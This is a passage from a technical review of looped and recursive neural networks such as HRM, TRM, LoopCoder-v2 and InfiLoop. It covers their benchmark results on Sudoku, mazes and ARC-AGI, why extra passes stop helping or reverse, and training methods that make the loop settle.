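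Researchers could test both explanations in one experiment by training looped and fixed-depth models with equal compute on text rich in reasoning problems, repeating each run several times, and reporting both loss and accuracy. The text would also include invented facts, some repeated a few times and others hundreds of times. If extra passes help with retrieval but not storage, looped models should beat fixed-depth models with the same number of parameters on the rarer facts, but lose that lead as their weights run out of room to store more.

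## What do very small recursive networks show?

Solving a Sudoku takes many steps of reasoning but almost no stored facts, so it suits a network with few parameters that makes many passes. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), with 27 million parameters, and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), with about 7 million, are two such networks. In 2025, both beat far larger language models of the time at Sudoku and mazes, and most of them at abstract grid puzzles. Both depend on repeated passes, but on the abstract puzzles the repetition mattered more during training than in use, and much of the score came from other parts of the method.

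### How the two networks work

Sapient, an AI lab in Singapore, presented HRM in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025). HRM consists of two four-layer transformers, loosely inspired by brain processes that run at different speeds. The fast transformer updates its state twice, then the slow one updates once, and HRM runs this cycle twice before giving an answer. It repeats the whole process up to 16 times, each time starting from the states it last reached, for an effective depth of up to 384 layers.

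Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced both transformers with a single network f that has only two layers. TRM keeps the question x, its current answer y and a scratch state z, all in the form of numbers. One improvement step works like this:

1. Update the scratch state six times: z ← f(x + y + z).
2. Revise the answer once: y ← f(y + z).
3. Go through 1 and 2 twice more.

TRM uses the same weights to update its scratch state and its answer. The two kinds of update differ in their inputs, since only the scratch updates include x. Each improvement step consists of three rounds of six scratch updates and one answer update, or 21 passes. TRM makes up to 16 improvement steps, so its two layers can run 336 times each, for an effective depth of 672. It fills in every cell of the grid at once instead of writing tokens in order.

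During training, the loss compares TRM's current answer with the solution after every improvement step, a method called deep supervision. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights, and the next step continues from the latest y and z. Gradients do not flow back into earlier steps, so each step has to improve whatever state it receives, much as in the maze networks of Bansal and colleagues. The network also learns to predict whether its answer is correct, and training moves on to another puzzle when the prediction is yes. In use, TRM always makes all 16 steps.

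Within an improvement step, TRM computes gradients through all seven passes of the last cycle. HRM computed them through only the last two of its six passes, on the assumption that its states had reached a fixed point by then, but Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that they were still changing. TRM's accuracy on hard Sudokus fell from 87.4 percent to 56.5 percent with HRM's shortcut, to 71.9 percent with a single state instead of separate answer and scratch states, and to 79.5 percent with four layers and fewer passes. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit because there are so few training puzzles.

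### Scores, and the language models they beat

Both teams trained a separate network for each benchmark. Sudoku-Extreme has 1,000 training puzzles and about 423,000 test puzzles, all very difficult. In Maze-Hard, the network must find the shortest path through a 30×30 maze. Each task in ARC-AGI, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, includes a few pairs of colored grids, each pair showing a grid before and after a transformation. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has harder tasks of the same kind. The table gives the percentage of puzzles with every cell correct, with two attempts allowed on ARC-AGI.

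| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, no repetition | 27M | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 27M | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM with attention | 7M | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM without attention | 5M to 19M | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini-high | not published | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.5 | 3.0 |
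| Grok 4 | 1.7T | not tested | not tested | 66.7 | 16.0 |

The version without attention has a layer that mixes information between fixed positions in the grid. This works very well on a 9×9 Sudoku but not at all on large mazes, so the better architecture depends on the puzzle.

The language models in the table date from 2025, and the strongest already did better than TRM on ARC-AGI, a gap that soon widened. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports the standings on ARC-AGI-2 as of January 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 percent at $0.81 per task, and 54 percent at $31 per task when extra software made it refine its answers repeatedly. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24 percent at $0.20 per task. These scores come from different sets of hidden tasks, while TRM's 8 percent comes from a public set, but the gaps in score are too large for that to matter much.

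The small networks trained on the benchmarks themselves, and Chollet and colleagues suspect that large models had also seen a lot of ARC data. They suspect this because Gemini 3 used the benchmark's color names in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC.

In 2026, specialized networks still had a large lead over language models on some puzzles. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) tested a TRM on 49 pencil puzzles of five types, including Sudoku and others that involve shading cells or placing lights. The TRM solved 62.6 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6, the best of seven language models that answered directly, solved 34.7 percent. The TRM had trained on about 99,000 examples of such puzzles, but no one outside the companies that built the language models knows how many those models had trained on.

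### Where the ARC-AGI scores come from

In August 2025, ARC Prize, the organization that runs the ARC-AGI competitions, tested HRM and confirmed that it does well for its size, scoring 32 percent on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2 percent on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks (*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*). It then changed one part of the method at a time. In December, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on a trained TRM that ARC Prize had released (*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*). The table combines both sets of results on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1.

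| Part of the method | Network | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several improvement steps, each with its own training signal | HRM | 19 | 39 |
| Two coupled modules instead of an ordinary transformer | HRM | 35.7 | 39.0 |
| Training on other tasks besides those in the test | HRM | 31 | 41 |
| Correct task identifier | TRM | 0 | 40.00 |
| Voting over 1,000 versions of each puzzle | TRM | 29.25 | 40.00 |
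| Four recursion steps in use instead of one | TRM | 38.25 | 40.50 |

These effects overlap, so they can't be added up, but HRM's hierarchical design accounts for very little of its performance. An ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters scored within about 5 points of HRM when the rest of the setup was unchanged, even though HRM used more compute.

HRM's accuracy rose by 13 points when it took two improvement steps instead of one, and doubled with eight. ARC Prize then tested the effect of extra steps in training separately from their effect in use. A network trained with up to 16 steps but run with only one scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one. Running more steps in use added much less, so repetition helped mainly by training a better network.

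The TRM results support the same conclusion, since the network reached 94 percent of its final accuracy after one recursion step, and running it for six steps instead of four made no difference. Roye-Azar and colleagues call these steps latent cycles, which seems to mean updates of the scratch state rather than full improvement steps. If so, the test does not show how much the 16 improvement steps contribute.

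**Training on the test tasks.** HRM trained on the example pairs of 960 tasks, including the 400 it was later tested on, though never on the test answers. When ARC Prize removed the other 560 tasks, the network still scored 31 percent. Most of its score therefore came from learning each test task from that task's own examples, rather than from skills learned on other tasks. *How to Train Your HRM* explains that this training is unavoidable because every task uses a new rule. The training also makes the network expensive to run for its size, at $1.48 per hidden ARC-AGI-1 task.

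When HRM and TRM solve a test grid, they receive only the grid and a task identifier, not the example pairs. During training, they learn a list of numbers for each identifier that indicates which rule to apply. TRM got every task wrong when given a blank or random identifier, as expected, because nothing else in the input specifies the rule. The network therefore cannot attempt a new task until it has trained on it.

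**Data augmentation and voting.** Both teams created up to 1,000 versions of each task by rotating or reflecting the grids and swapping colors. ARC Prize found that 300 versions worked almost as well and that 30 came within 4 percent of the best result. When tested, the networks solve many versions of a puzzle, undo the changes in each answer and choose the most common result. Voting raised TRM's score by 10.75 points. ARC Prize reports that it had only a limited effect for HRM and considers augmentation more important in training.

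Augmentation can also lower accuracy. A maze may have several shortest paths, and the standard labels include only one, chosen by a tie-breaking rule. Rotating or reflecting the maze and its labelled path can produce a label that breaks this rule. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found that TRM scored 84.6 percent without augmentation and 11.7 percent with these inconsistent copies. When they recomputed the path for every copy, TRM reached 94.5 percent, compared with the 85.3 percent originally published.

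### Looping at equal compute

The results so far do not show whether separate layers would have made better use of the same compute. *Universal Reasoning Model* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ARC-AGI-1, allowing a single attempt. A four-layer block run eight times scored 40.0 percent. A network with 32 separate layers of the same width used the same compute and had eight times as many parameters, but scored 23.75 percent. Two layers run eight times used half the compute and still scored 36.25 percent.

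Looping helps much more here than it has in language models at equal compute, but the unlooped networks may have been poorly trained. One with 16 wider layers scored zero, which suggests its training failed. An eight-layer network scored 8.5 percent, while the small network without repetition in the earlier table, which is about the same size, scored 21.0 percent with two attempts.

Gao and colleagues then improved the looped network to make the Universal Reasoning Model. Running the first two of the eight passes without gradients raised the score from 40.0 to 45.3 percent. Adding a short convolution, which mixes each position with its neighbor inside the feed-forward layers, raised it to 53.8 percent. On ARC-AGI-2 the model scored 16.0 percent. The gain from leaving out some gradients contrasts with the language-model experiments of Schwethelm and colleagues, where truncation made each pass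 less useful. But leaving out gradients for every pass except the last reduced a two-layer version's accuracy from 36.25 to 22.5 percent.

### What happens during the passes

In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) tracked HRM's error step by step on individual Sudokus. The error usually dropped quickly, stayed level for many steps, and then either fell abruptly to zero or never reached it. In many failures, the network's state had settled at a false fixed point, which corresponded to a wrong grid. In one case they examined closely, the wrong grid had few rule violations, and the number rose slightly along the direct route to the solution before falling to zero.

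Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is closer to guessing than to reasoning. MIT's Poggio Lab disagrees and describes the network as "genuinely refining", because rule violations gradually disappear from its Sudoku grids. The error falls smoothly when averaged over many puzzles. But sudden jumps at different steps on different puzzles would also produce a smooth average, so the curves for individual puzzles are better evidence.

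HRM could fail even on a Sudoku with a single empty cell. It had trained only on very hard puzzles, and on easy ones it kept a correct answer only about 75 percent of the time. Ren and Liu fixed this by adding partly solved copies of the training puzzles, which also raised accuracy on the hard ones from 55.0 to 59.9 percent. They then had the network make many attempts at each puzzle. Some attempts used a copy with the digits relabeled, which is logically the same puzzle but a new input to the network. Others used weights saved at different points in training. A vote among the attempts that finished raised accuracy to 96.9 percent.

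Running the same network for longer can solve puzzles it failed at first, so not every failure is a permanent trap. Krishna, Singh and colleagues (*When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, 2026) ran two trained TRMs on 1,000 hard Sudokus for 512 improvement steps instead of 16. By the end, the models had solved more than two thirds of the puzzles that were unsolved after 16 steps. The table compares their accuracy, in percent, with that of other long runs.

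| Network | Puzzles | After 16 steps | After a longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM with attention | Hard Sudokus | 59.2 | 87.5 (512 steps) |
| TRM without attention | Hard Sudokus | 74.4 | 91.9 (512 steps) |
| Simplified TRM | Sudoku-Extreme | 91.2 | 96.7 (64 steps) |
| TRM with attention | Placing queens on a 16×16 board | 48.1 | 68.8 (320 steps) |
| TRM with attention | Five types of pencil puzzle | 62.6 | 69.4 (1,600 steps) |

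The attention version typically took 62 steps on the puzzles it solved late. These solutions also came suddenly. In 99.3 percent of these puzzles, the answer state changed more at the solving step than at any earlier step, and hardly changed afterward. Of the 875 puzzles the network solved, 859 stayed solved, and the other 16 lost the correct answer but regained it by the last step. The unsolved puzzles were no harder than the solved ones by the dataset's own ratings. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) pursues much longer runs.

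Krishna and colleagues also measured how a solved state responds to a small disturbance. A disturbance along the direction the state was already moving in typically shrank to about a third of its size or less in one step, while one in the most sensitive direction grew about 27-fold. Sixteen steps later, the disturbance in the most sensitive direction had shrunk to about a tenth of its original size in the version with attention, but was still almost twice its original size in the version without it. A correct answer can therefore persist even though the network does not pull every nearby state back towards it.

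### More attempts or more passes

Extra computation can also go into separate attempts at the same puzzle. Without retraining TRM, Sghaier and colleagues added random noise to its state at every improvement step and ran 100 attempts in parallel. They kept the answer that the network rated most likely to be correct, using the same score that was used during training to determine when to move on from a puzzle.

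On the five types of pencil puzzle, 100 attempts of 16 steps each solved 89.8 percent of puzzles, while a single run of 1,600 steps, which used the same compute, solved 69.4 percent. For one puzzle that TRM normally failed, 8 of 100 noisy attempts found the solution and the other 92 stayed stuck. Noise in the early steps helped most. Adding noise only in the second half of the run gave a result about 6 points lower than adding it throughout, which suggests that the early steps largely determine an attempt's outcome.

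The method raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 87.3 to 98.75 percent, but it helped much less where the network could not identify a correct answer. On mazes, at least one attempt was correct in 95.7 percent of cases, but choosing an attempt by the network's own score gave only 84.5 percent accuracy, and a majority vote gave 87.0 percent. On ARC-AGI-2, accuracy rose from 7.4 to 8.5 percent when one answer was allowed and did not change when two were allowed. Sghaier and colleagues suspect that such tasks gain less because their answers are harder to check.

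A better loop can also raise accuracy without more attempts. Glass and colleagues merged TRM's two states into one, s, which changes at every pass by the rule

s ← (1 − a) × s + a × f(s + x),

leaving out a normalization step. The rate a differs between the numbers in the state. Where a is 1, a number holds only the latest output, and where a is 1/49, it averages over many passes. The network reads its answer only from the slower half. With the same parameters and compute as TRM, this version solved 92.1 percent of Sudoku-Extreme at its best, compared with 88.3 for their own TRM. It scored 50.0 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3 on ARC-AGI-2. When they set every rate to 1, the network still solved 99.3 percent of its training puzzles but only 55.0 percent of new ones. The averaging therefore seems to prevent memorization, which may be what TRM's slowly changing answer state did as well.

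### What carries over to general models

A general model has to handle tasks that no one prepared it for, and these networks cannot do that on ARC-AGI. A language model can read a few examples in its prompt and apply the rule straight away, while HRM and TRM need training to associate the rule with an identifier. A network isn't always limited to one kind of puzzle, since one TRM learned six types of pencil puzzle with a single set of weights, but it trained on thousands of examples of each type.

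The finding that smaller networks do better probably won't carry over either. It comes from benchmarks with about a thousand training examples and almost nothing to memorize, where extra parameters mostly make overfitting easier. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that adding parameters through mixture-of-experts layers made TRM much worse at new puzzles. But in the language models of *SMELT*, such layers allowed looping to beat an ordinary model at equal compute.

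Training the network to improve its answer at every step seems more likely to transfer. Ouro already computes a loss after each pass, although it lost accuracy when run for more than four passes. TRM can run for far longer on Sudoku, perhaps because no gradient links one improvement step to the next and each step has to work from whatever state it receives. No experiment here tests that explanation in a language model. Running noisy attempts in parallel could also work in a larger looped model, but only on problems where the model can identify the correct answer among its attempts.

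## Why do the gains shrink or reverse?

Extra passes stop helping once they barely change a model's internal state, and they do harm when they change a state that was already right. Simple arithmetic explains why the gains shrink. Whether they reverse depends on how the model learned to loop, so changes to training can partly prevent reversals.

### How fast a state settles

Suppose each pass multiplies the distance between the state and a fixed point by a constant, ρ. After t passes, the distance is ρᵗ times the original. The table gives ρᵗ as a percentage.

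| ρ | After 4 passes | After 8 | After 20 | After 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 0.4 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 41 | 17 | 1.2 | under 0.001 |
| 0.95 | 81 | 66 | 36 | 3.8 |
| 1.05 | 122 | 148 | 265 | 2,270 |

If each pass multiplies the state's distance from the fixed point by ρ = 0.8, the first five passes cover 67 percent of the original distance. Passes 16 to 20 take just as much computation but cover only 2.4 percent. About 1 percent is left after 20 passes, so later passes change almost nothing. If ρ is above 1, the state moves away from the fixed point.

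The answer changes only when the state crosses a boundary between one output and another, so it can become final long before the state stops moving. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, give a condition for this. If the next pass moves the state by δ, and each later move is ρ times as long as the one before, all the remaining moves add up to

δ + ρδ + ρ²δ + … = δ / (1 − ρ),

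which is 5δ at ρ = 0.8. If the nearest boundary is farther away than that, no number of extra passes can change the answer, whether it is right or wrong.

A real state consists of thousands of numbers, and it settles faster in some directions than in others. The slowest direction determines how quickly it settles in the long run. A disturbance can first grow for a few passes, as Krishna and colleagues observed in TRM. In the Sudoku network that Viakhirev and colleagues designed, one pass could enlarge a small disturbance more than fivefold, but the state still settled.

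Some models need few passes because they start close to the fixed point. *Solve the Loop* trained language models to reach a fixed point, and the part of the model that supplies the first guess learned to put it near that point. The model then predicted text well with no passes. In the same tests, Prairie and colleagues' looped model, Parcae, improved up to about 8 passes and then leveled off.

### States that settle in the wrong place, or never

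In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) describe a trained loop as a landscape of attractors, which are states or small regions that draw nearby states towards them. On some Sudokus, every attractor they found corresponded to a wrong grid, so neither more passes nor a new starting point could help. Other Sudokus had attractors for both the correct grid and wrong ones, as in the HRM failures that Ren and Liu examined. More passes then help only if the state starts where it will be drawn towards the correct grid, and a new starting point gives it another chance to do so.

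Fast settling doesn't show that a model is good. Viakhirev and colleagues removed the part of their Sudoku network that exchanges information along rows, columns and boxes. The reduced network settled more strongly than any other version but solved no puzzles.

Repeating a rule can also fail to reach the right fixed point. The square-root method described earlier replaces a guess g with the average of g and a/g. Without the averaging, the rule becomes g ← a/g. With a = 2 and a first guess of 1, the guesses alternate between 2 and 1. √2 is still a fixed point, but the guesses never converge to it. Averaging the old value with the new one is a form of damping, and several of the looped models below use it.

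A state can also drift slowly in one direction. If it is 30 units from a boundary and moves one unit per pass, the answer stays the same for 30 passes and then changes. So an answer that has stayed the same for many passes may still change.

It is unclear whether Huginn's states settle. In the second part of *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang and colleagues describe them as approaching fixed points, and treat a token as converged once its state changes by less than 2 percent per pass. Viakhirev and colleagues measured whether small differences between states shrink, and by that test none of 2,585 tokens settled. Both findings can be true, since a state can change very little on each pass and still never settle.

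Some tasks have no final state for a model to settle into. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells all update by a fixed rule at every step. A model that simulates one has to keep changing its state and stop at the right step. Shapiro's converted model had the same difficulty with chains of names, where extra passes moved it on to the next name.

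### Overthinking since 2022

In Bansal and colleagues' maze experiments, overthinking occurred because the networks lost information about the original maze and learned behavior tied to particular pass numbers. Later studies found other causes in looped transformers.

One reason the gains shrink or reverse is that training usually rewards a model for reaching an answer but not for keeping it. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) examines models that work through a sequence about one position per pass. On sequences of 32 items, models graded only on their final output were right every time when run for the number of passes used in training, but only 22.3 percent of the time after 64 passes.

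The tiny puzzle networks sometimes have the same problem. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, which introduces a network called InfiLoop, reports long runs of a TRM on Sudoku-Extreme. The TRM's accuracy peaked at 62.2 percent after 468 layer computations and fell to 58.1 percent after 1,872. In the second half of the run, the TRM overwrote 20.9 percent of the correct cells with a wrong digit at least once. Of the puzzles it had solved, 19.7 percent became wrong again within the next 36 updates.

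By contrast, Krishna and colleagues' TRM kept improving over 512 steps. The difference may be due to the schedule. The InfiLoop team apparently ran TRM with 12 scratch updates for each revision of the answer, twice as many as in training. A retrained TRM reached 83.65 percent in longer runs reported in the same paper, so the decline was not inevitable even under that schedule.

Language models can start to get worse soon after they exceed the number of passes they were trained with. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) reports that Ouro-1.4B, which was trained with four passes, predicted 60.5 percent of next tokens correctly at its best but 58.0 percent after six passes. It also became overconfident, with the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rising from a low of 5.7 percentage points to 8.7 after the sixth pass. But Huginn, which was trained with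 varying numbers of passes, improved from 45.4 to 62.0 percent over its passes.

Extra passes can also make Huginn less accurate. Viakhirev and colleagues found that on problems that require carrying a digit, it scored 69 percent with 8 passes but zero with 32 or more, where it answered every question with the same wrong token. Yet Huginn was trained with an average of 32 passes, and it does better with 32 than with 8 on most benchmarks. The point at which more passes hurt accuracy therefore depends on the task as well as on the trained depth.

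Averages can also hide harm from extra passes within the trained depth. In *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers*, You, Fu and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3-1.7B into an Ouro-style model with two passes and a Huginn-style model with three, then compared the loss on each token after the first and last passes. In the Ouro-style model, the extra pass made the prediction worse for 21.7 percent of tokens and made practically no difference for another 52.3 percent. In the Huginn-style model, the figures were 15.9 and 33.5 percent. Such models gained little from higher loop counts, but a version that learned which tokens needed more passes kept improving up to a limit of eight.

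According to *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026), a looped model that runs past its trained depth may also keep rechecking work it has already done in its written output, often until it reaches the length limit. The paper's method, Altum, uses a large language model to inspect the looped model's weights, diagnose the fault and edit the part that produces the output, without further training.

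Running a model for more passes than it was trained with does not always make it worse. *SanSi* (2026) presents a model trained with eight passes and tests it on puzzles that need an exact number of dependent steps. On chains of statements about who is lying, the model could reliably handle 3 steps after one pass, 6 after two and 11 after four, although the longest chains in training had 8 steps. Running it for more than eight passes did not help.

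### LoopCoder-v2, where two passes beat three

In all these cases, a model ran longer than it should have. *LoopCoder-v2* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows a different kind of reversal, in which models trained with more passes turned out worse. It compares four versions of a 7-billion-parameter coding model, trained from scratch with one, two, three and four passes. Each version trained on 18 trillion tokens, half text and half code, then on the same 6 million instruction examples, and ran with the same number of passes it had trained with. The table gives their scores. SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing bugs from real reports, LiveCodeBench on programming problems, BFCL on calling software tools, and Mind2Web on website tasks.

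| Benchmark | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 43.0 | 64.4 | 27.6 | 22.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 14.0 | 31.0 | 11.0 | 9.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.4 | 35.4 | 28.6 | 24.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 81.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 | 76.8 |
| BFCL | 32.2 | 40.1 | 36.3 | 39.5 |
| Mind2Web | 35.3 | 34.5 | 35.1 | 41.4 |
| Average of ten benchmarks | 38.0 | 46.5 | 36.9 | 34.3 |

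On SWE-bench Verified, the two-pass model scored 21 points above the single-pass model, but the three-pass model scored 15 points below it. The decline is much smaller on most other benchmarks, and on Mind2Web the four-pass model did best. Shrinking gains cannot explain a score below the single-pass model, because if the third pass added nothing, the three-pass model should score about as well as the two-pass one.

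The team's explanation lies in the model's parallel design. In an ordinary looped model, the second pass on a token has to wait for the first, so generating text takes longer with every pass. LoopCoder-v2 avoids the wait by shifting the states by one position between passes:

input to pass r at token i = embedding of token i + state of token i − 1 after pass r − 1.

When the model generates token i, it has already finished all its passes on token i − 1, so it can run every pass on token i at the same time. It also saves memory by keeping the full attention data only from the first pass. Later passes combine that data with a window of 64 recent tokens from their own pass.

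The drawback is that a token never directly receives its own state from the previous pass. On pass 2, token 10 starts from its own embedding and the first-pass state of token 9. On pass 3, it starts from the second-pass state of token 9, which built on the first-pass state of token 8. Attention can still recover some of what token 10 computed earlier, but the direct input always comes from the preceding token.

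Yang, Guo and colleagues measured this mismatch as the average distance between the states of neighboring tokens, and found that it stayed about the same from pass to pass. They argue that the mismatch does about the same harm on each extra pass while the benefit shrinks, so from the third pass on the harm outweighs the benefit. Their measurements support parts of this account. In the four-pass model, token states varied most from one another after the second pass, and the second and third passes each partly reversed the direction of the previous update.

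But the evidence that the harm outweighs the benefit is weak. The team reports that the harm is 30 to 45 times the gain, but one is a distance between states and the other a change in output probabilities, so the ratio has no clear meaning. The change in output was 1.75 on the second pass, 1.32 on the third and 1.58 on the fourth, so it did not collapse. The correct next token also kept rising in the model's ranking as the passes continued. The team reports one model per loop count and did not train one without the shift, so the experiment cannot isolate the shift's effect.

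Yang, Guo and colleagues point out that ordinary looping has no such shift, so the reversal may not apply to it. In the controlled comparison by Marchenko and colleagues, an ordinary looped model kept improving on GSM8K up to four passes, which suggests that it doesn't. LoopCoder-v2 is therefore good evidence that a faster form of looping can have a low limit on useful passes, but much weaker evidence that two passes are best in general.

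### Training with varied loop counts

Most remedies for overthinking make extra passes less harmful, but only some make them useful. The simplest is to vary the number of passes during training, so that the model has to keep its answer once it finds one, because any later pass could be the last. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* tests this with the average number of passes held equal. After 64 passes, models always trained with four passes beyond a set number were right 30.0 percent of the time, while models trained with a random zero to eight extra passes were right 85.6 percent of the time.

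The largest loop count in training matters too, as Kohli and colleagues found with chains of facts.

Varying the number of passes during training weakens a model's predictions at the depth that matters most. Huang and colleagues compared models trained with five passes every time with models trained with a varying number that averaged five. The constant models predicted text best at five passes, but in one test, the perplexity of such a model rose by more than 25 percent when it ran for 64 passes. The varied models stayed stable but predicted less well at five, because fewer of their training steps used that depth.

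A third method, meant to get more of both benefits, lets the model learn how often to train at each loop count. It raises the probability of counts that predict well, rewards a broad spread of counts and keeps the average near five. Its results fell between those of the other two methods. It did better at five passes than models trained with varied counts, and it was far more stable at other counts than models trained with a constant count.

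The reward for spread was necessary in the largest model, which had 1.6 billion parameters. That model scored 47.9 percent on GSM8K with the reward and 36.5 percent without it. Both scores come from a memory-saving mode that keeps attention data only from the last pass. A model with a constant five passes scored 50.6 percent with its full memory, but 21.2 percent in that mode. Truncated backpropagation also stabilized models. When a model trained with a constant five passes and gradients from only the last two, its perplexity rose by no more than 2 percent at 64 passes.

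### Input injection and its side effects

When Viakhirev and colleagues removed the extra input injection from their Sudoku network, it learned to copy its state unchanged from one pass to the next and did not solve the puzzles. But injection can lower scores on other tasks. Huang and colleagues compared looped models of 730 million parameters with and without injection, at their trained depth. Injection raised scores by 6.6 points on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks with worked examples in the prompt, and by 5.5 on HumanEval+, but lowered them by 3.6 on MATH500 and 2.5 on GSM8K.

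The second part of the study proposes a partial fix, which is to remove any component of the carried-over state that points along the injected input. Such a component strengthens or cancels the input, so removing it before each injection lets every pass receive the input at the same strength. This lowered perplexity by 0.3 to 1.4 percent compared with Parcae's injection method, with gains at all three model sizes.

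### Making the loop settle

Another approach is to train the model so that its state settles. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, first studied the source of instability in one-layer models trained on four-digit addition with four passes. Where normalization was applied mattered most. If a layer normalizes only its input, its output keeps adding to an unnormalized state, which grows until the answers fail. If it also normalizes the result, the state stays bounded but tends to settle where the answers are wrong. Extra layers before and after the loop made little difference. Training with random loop counts helped models that normalized only the input stay accurate far beyond the trained range, although their states still drifted.

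The STARS training method combines random loop counts with a penalty on instability. During training, it nudges the state in a direction that the block tends to enlarge and measures how much the nudge grows in one pass. This gives a rough estimate of the spectral radius, which corresponds to ρ when a state has many dimensions. Keeping it below 1 makes nearby states converge. Trained this way, the addition model got every problem right at every loop count tested.

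The team also applied STARS to Ouro-1.4B, using 400,000 maths problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five maths benchmarks.

| Passes | Original Ouro-1.4B | Ordinary fine-tuning | STARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.5 | 65.3 | 66.9 |
| 4 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 74.2 |
| 8 | 55.1 | 53.0 | 65.6 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, STARS raised the peak score and halved the drop that came with further passes. But eight passes still scored slightly worse than two, even though training had included runs of up to 16 passes. STARS completely fixed the problem on addition but only reduced it in a language model.

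Viakhirev and colleagues used a simpler penalty based on how far the state moves in the last pass of a training run. They trained small networks with 16 passes on easy problems, then tested them with up to 128 passes on harder problems of the same size. On Sudokus with more empty cells than in training, the share of valid solutions rose from 19 percent at 16 passes to 34 percent with extra passes. Without the penalty, the best result was 3 percent. Adding the penalty to a different network learning addition with long carries raised its accuracy from 12 to 88 percent, and extra passes no longer reduced accuracy.

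Across all the experiments, 164 networks learned their training task. Of these, 17 clearly settled, and none of them lost more than 0.4 percentage points from extra passes. Among networks that drifted or stayed on the borderline, between a fifth and a third lost more than 10 points. The evidence that settling also makes extra passes useful is weaker, because it varied by task and the team chose the best number of passes using the test problems themselves.

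Yang, Han and colleagues had tried a related penalty, on the change in the state between successive passes, and found almost no benefit. Their one-layer models had no input injection, which may be why. A model can satisfy such a penalty by leaving the state unchanged, and injection makes that harder.

The penalty did not transfer to Huginn. Viakhirev and colleagues instead trained a small set of added weights to pull Huginn's later states back towards its state after 8 passes. This raised accuracy at copying a digit from zero to 100 percent at 128 passes, even though the training had not included that task. But the added weights only preserved early answers, and no task improved beyond what Huginn could already do with few passes.

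Equilibrium Reasoners did gain from running longer. Huang, Geng and Kolter trained networks like TRM from random starting states and added a little noise at each step, so that the networks learned to reach the solution by many routes. They also damped each update slightly. Training used up to 16 steps, each with many layer computations. On Sudoku-Lite, a Sudoku test set that is easier to run, accuracy rose from 84.3 percent with 16 steps to 90.9 with 64, 94.6 with 256 and 96.1 with 1,024. The first fourfold increase in steps removed about 42 percent of the errors, and the last removed 28 percent of those that remained.

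The team got its highest result, 99.8 percent on Sudoku-Extreme, by running 128 separate starts of 64 steps each and keeping the attempt whose state changed least at the end. A single start reached 93.0 percent. Choosing the most settled attempt worked only because the team's training had made settled states likely to be correct. In an ordinary TRM, the same method could do worse than a majority vote.

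### InfiLoop and the longest runs

InfiLoop, from October 2026, is the strongest evidence that looping can keep improving accuracy over many passes. This TRM-style network with 7 million parameters solved 97.9 percent of Sudoku-Extreme, and its accuracy was still rising after more than 20,000 layer computations. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) describes another solver, which reached 95.11 percent with up to 35,000 damped steps.

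InfiLoop learns how much of each pass to accept. If h is the current state and z is the block's new output, the update is

h ← h + γ(z − h), with γ = w / (w + βD).

The new output replaces the state when γ = 1, as in TRM, and the state doesn't change when γ = 0. The weight w comes from a learned score of the new output, D is the accumulated weight of all earlier outputs, and β, which is about 0.44, sets how quickly old outputs fade. The network stores only running totals, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of passes.

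If every output had the same score, γ would settle at 1 − β, or 0.56. Instead, γ averaged about 0.40 while the network was searching, jumped to 0.91 on the update that completed the puzzle, and returned to 0.56 within six updates. The network had learned to accept less of an unfinished grid and almost all of a finished one. Every puzzle it solved stayed solved for at least 36 more updates, even when the researchers disturbed the state by up to 30 percent of its size.

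Damping alone does not explain the result. A version trained without the learned score, averaging old and new states in fixed proportions instead, solved 84.1 percent of puzzles with 1,872 layer computations, compared with 90.9 percent for the full network.

The 97.9 percent is the complete system's score under its own test procedure. A separate study of depth used a fixed sample of puzzles and gave lower scores. The last column of the table shows each gain divided by the added computation.

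| Layer computations | Puzzles solved (%) | Points gained per 1,000 added layer computations |
|---|---|---|
| 936 | 86.5 | |
| 1,872 | 90.9 | 4.7 |
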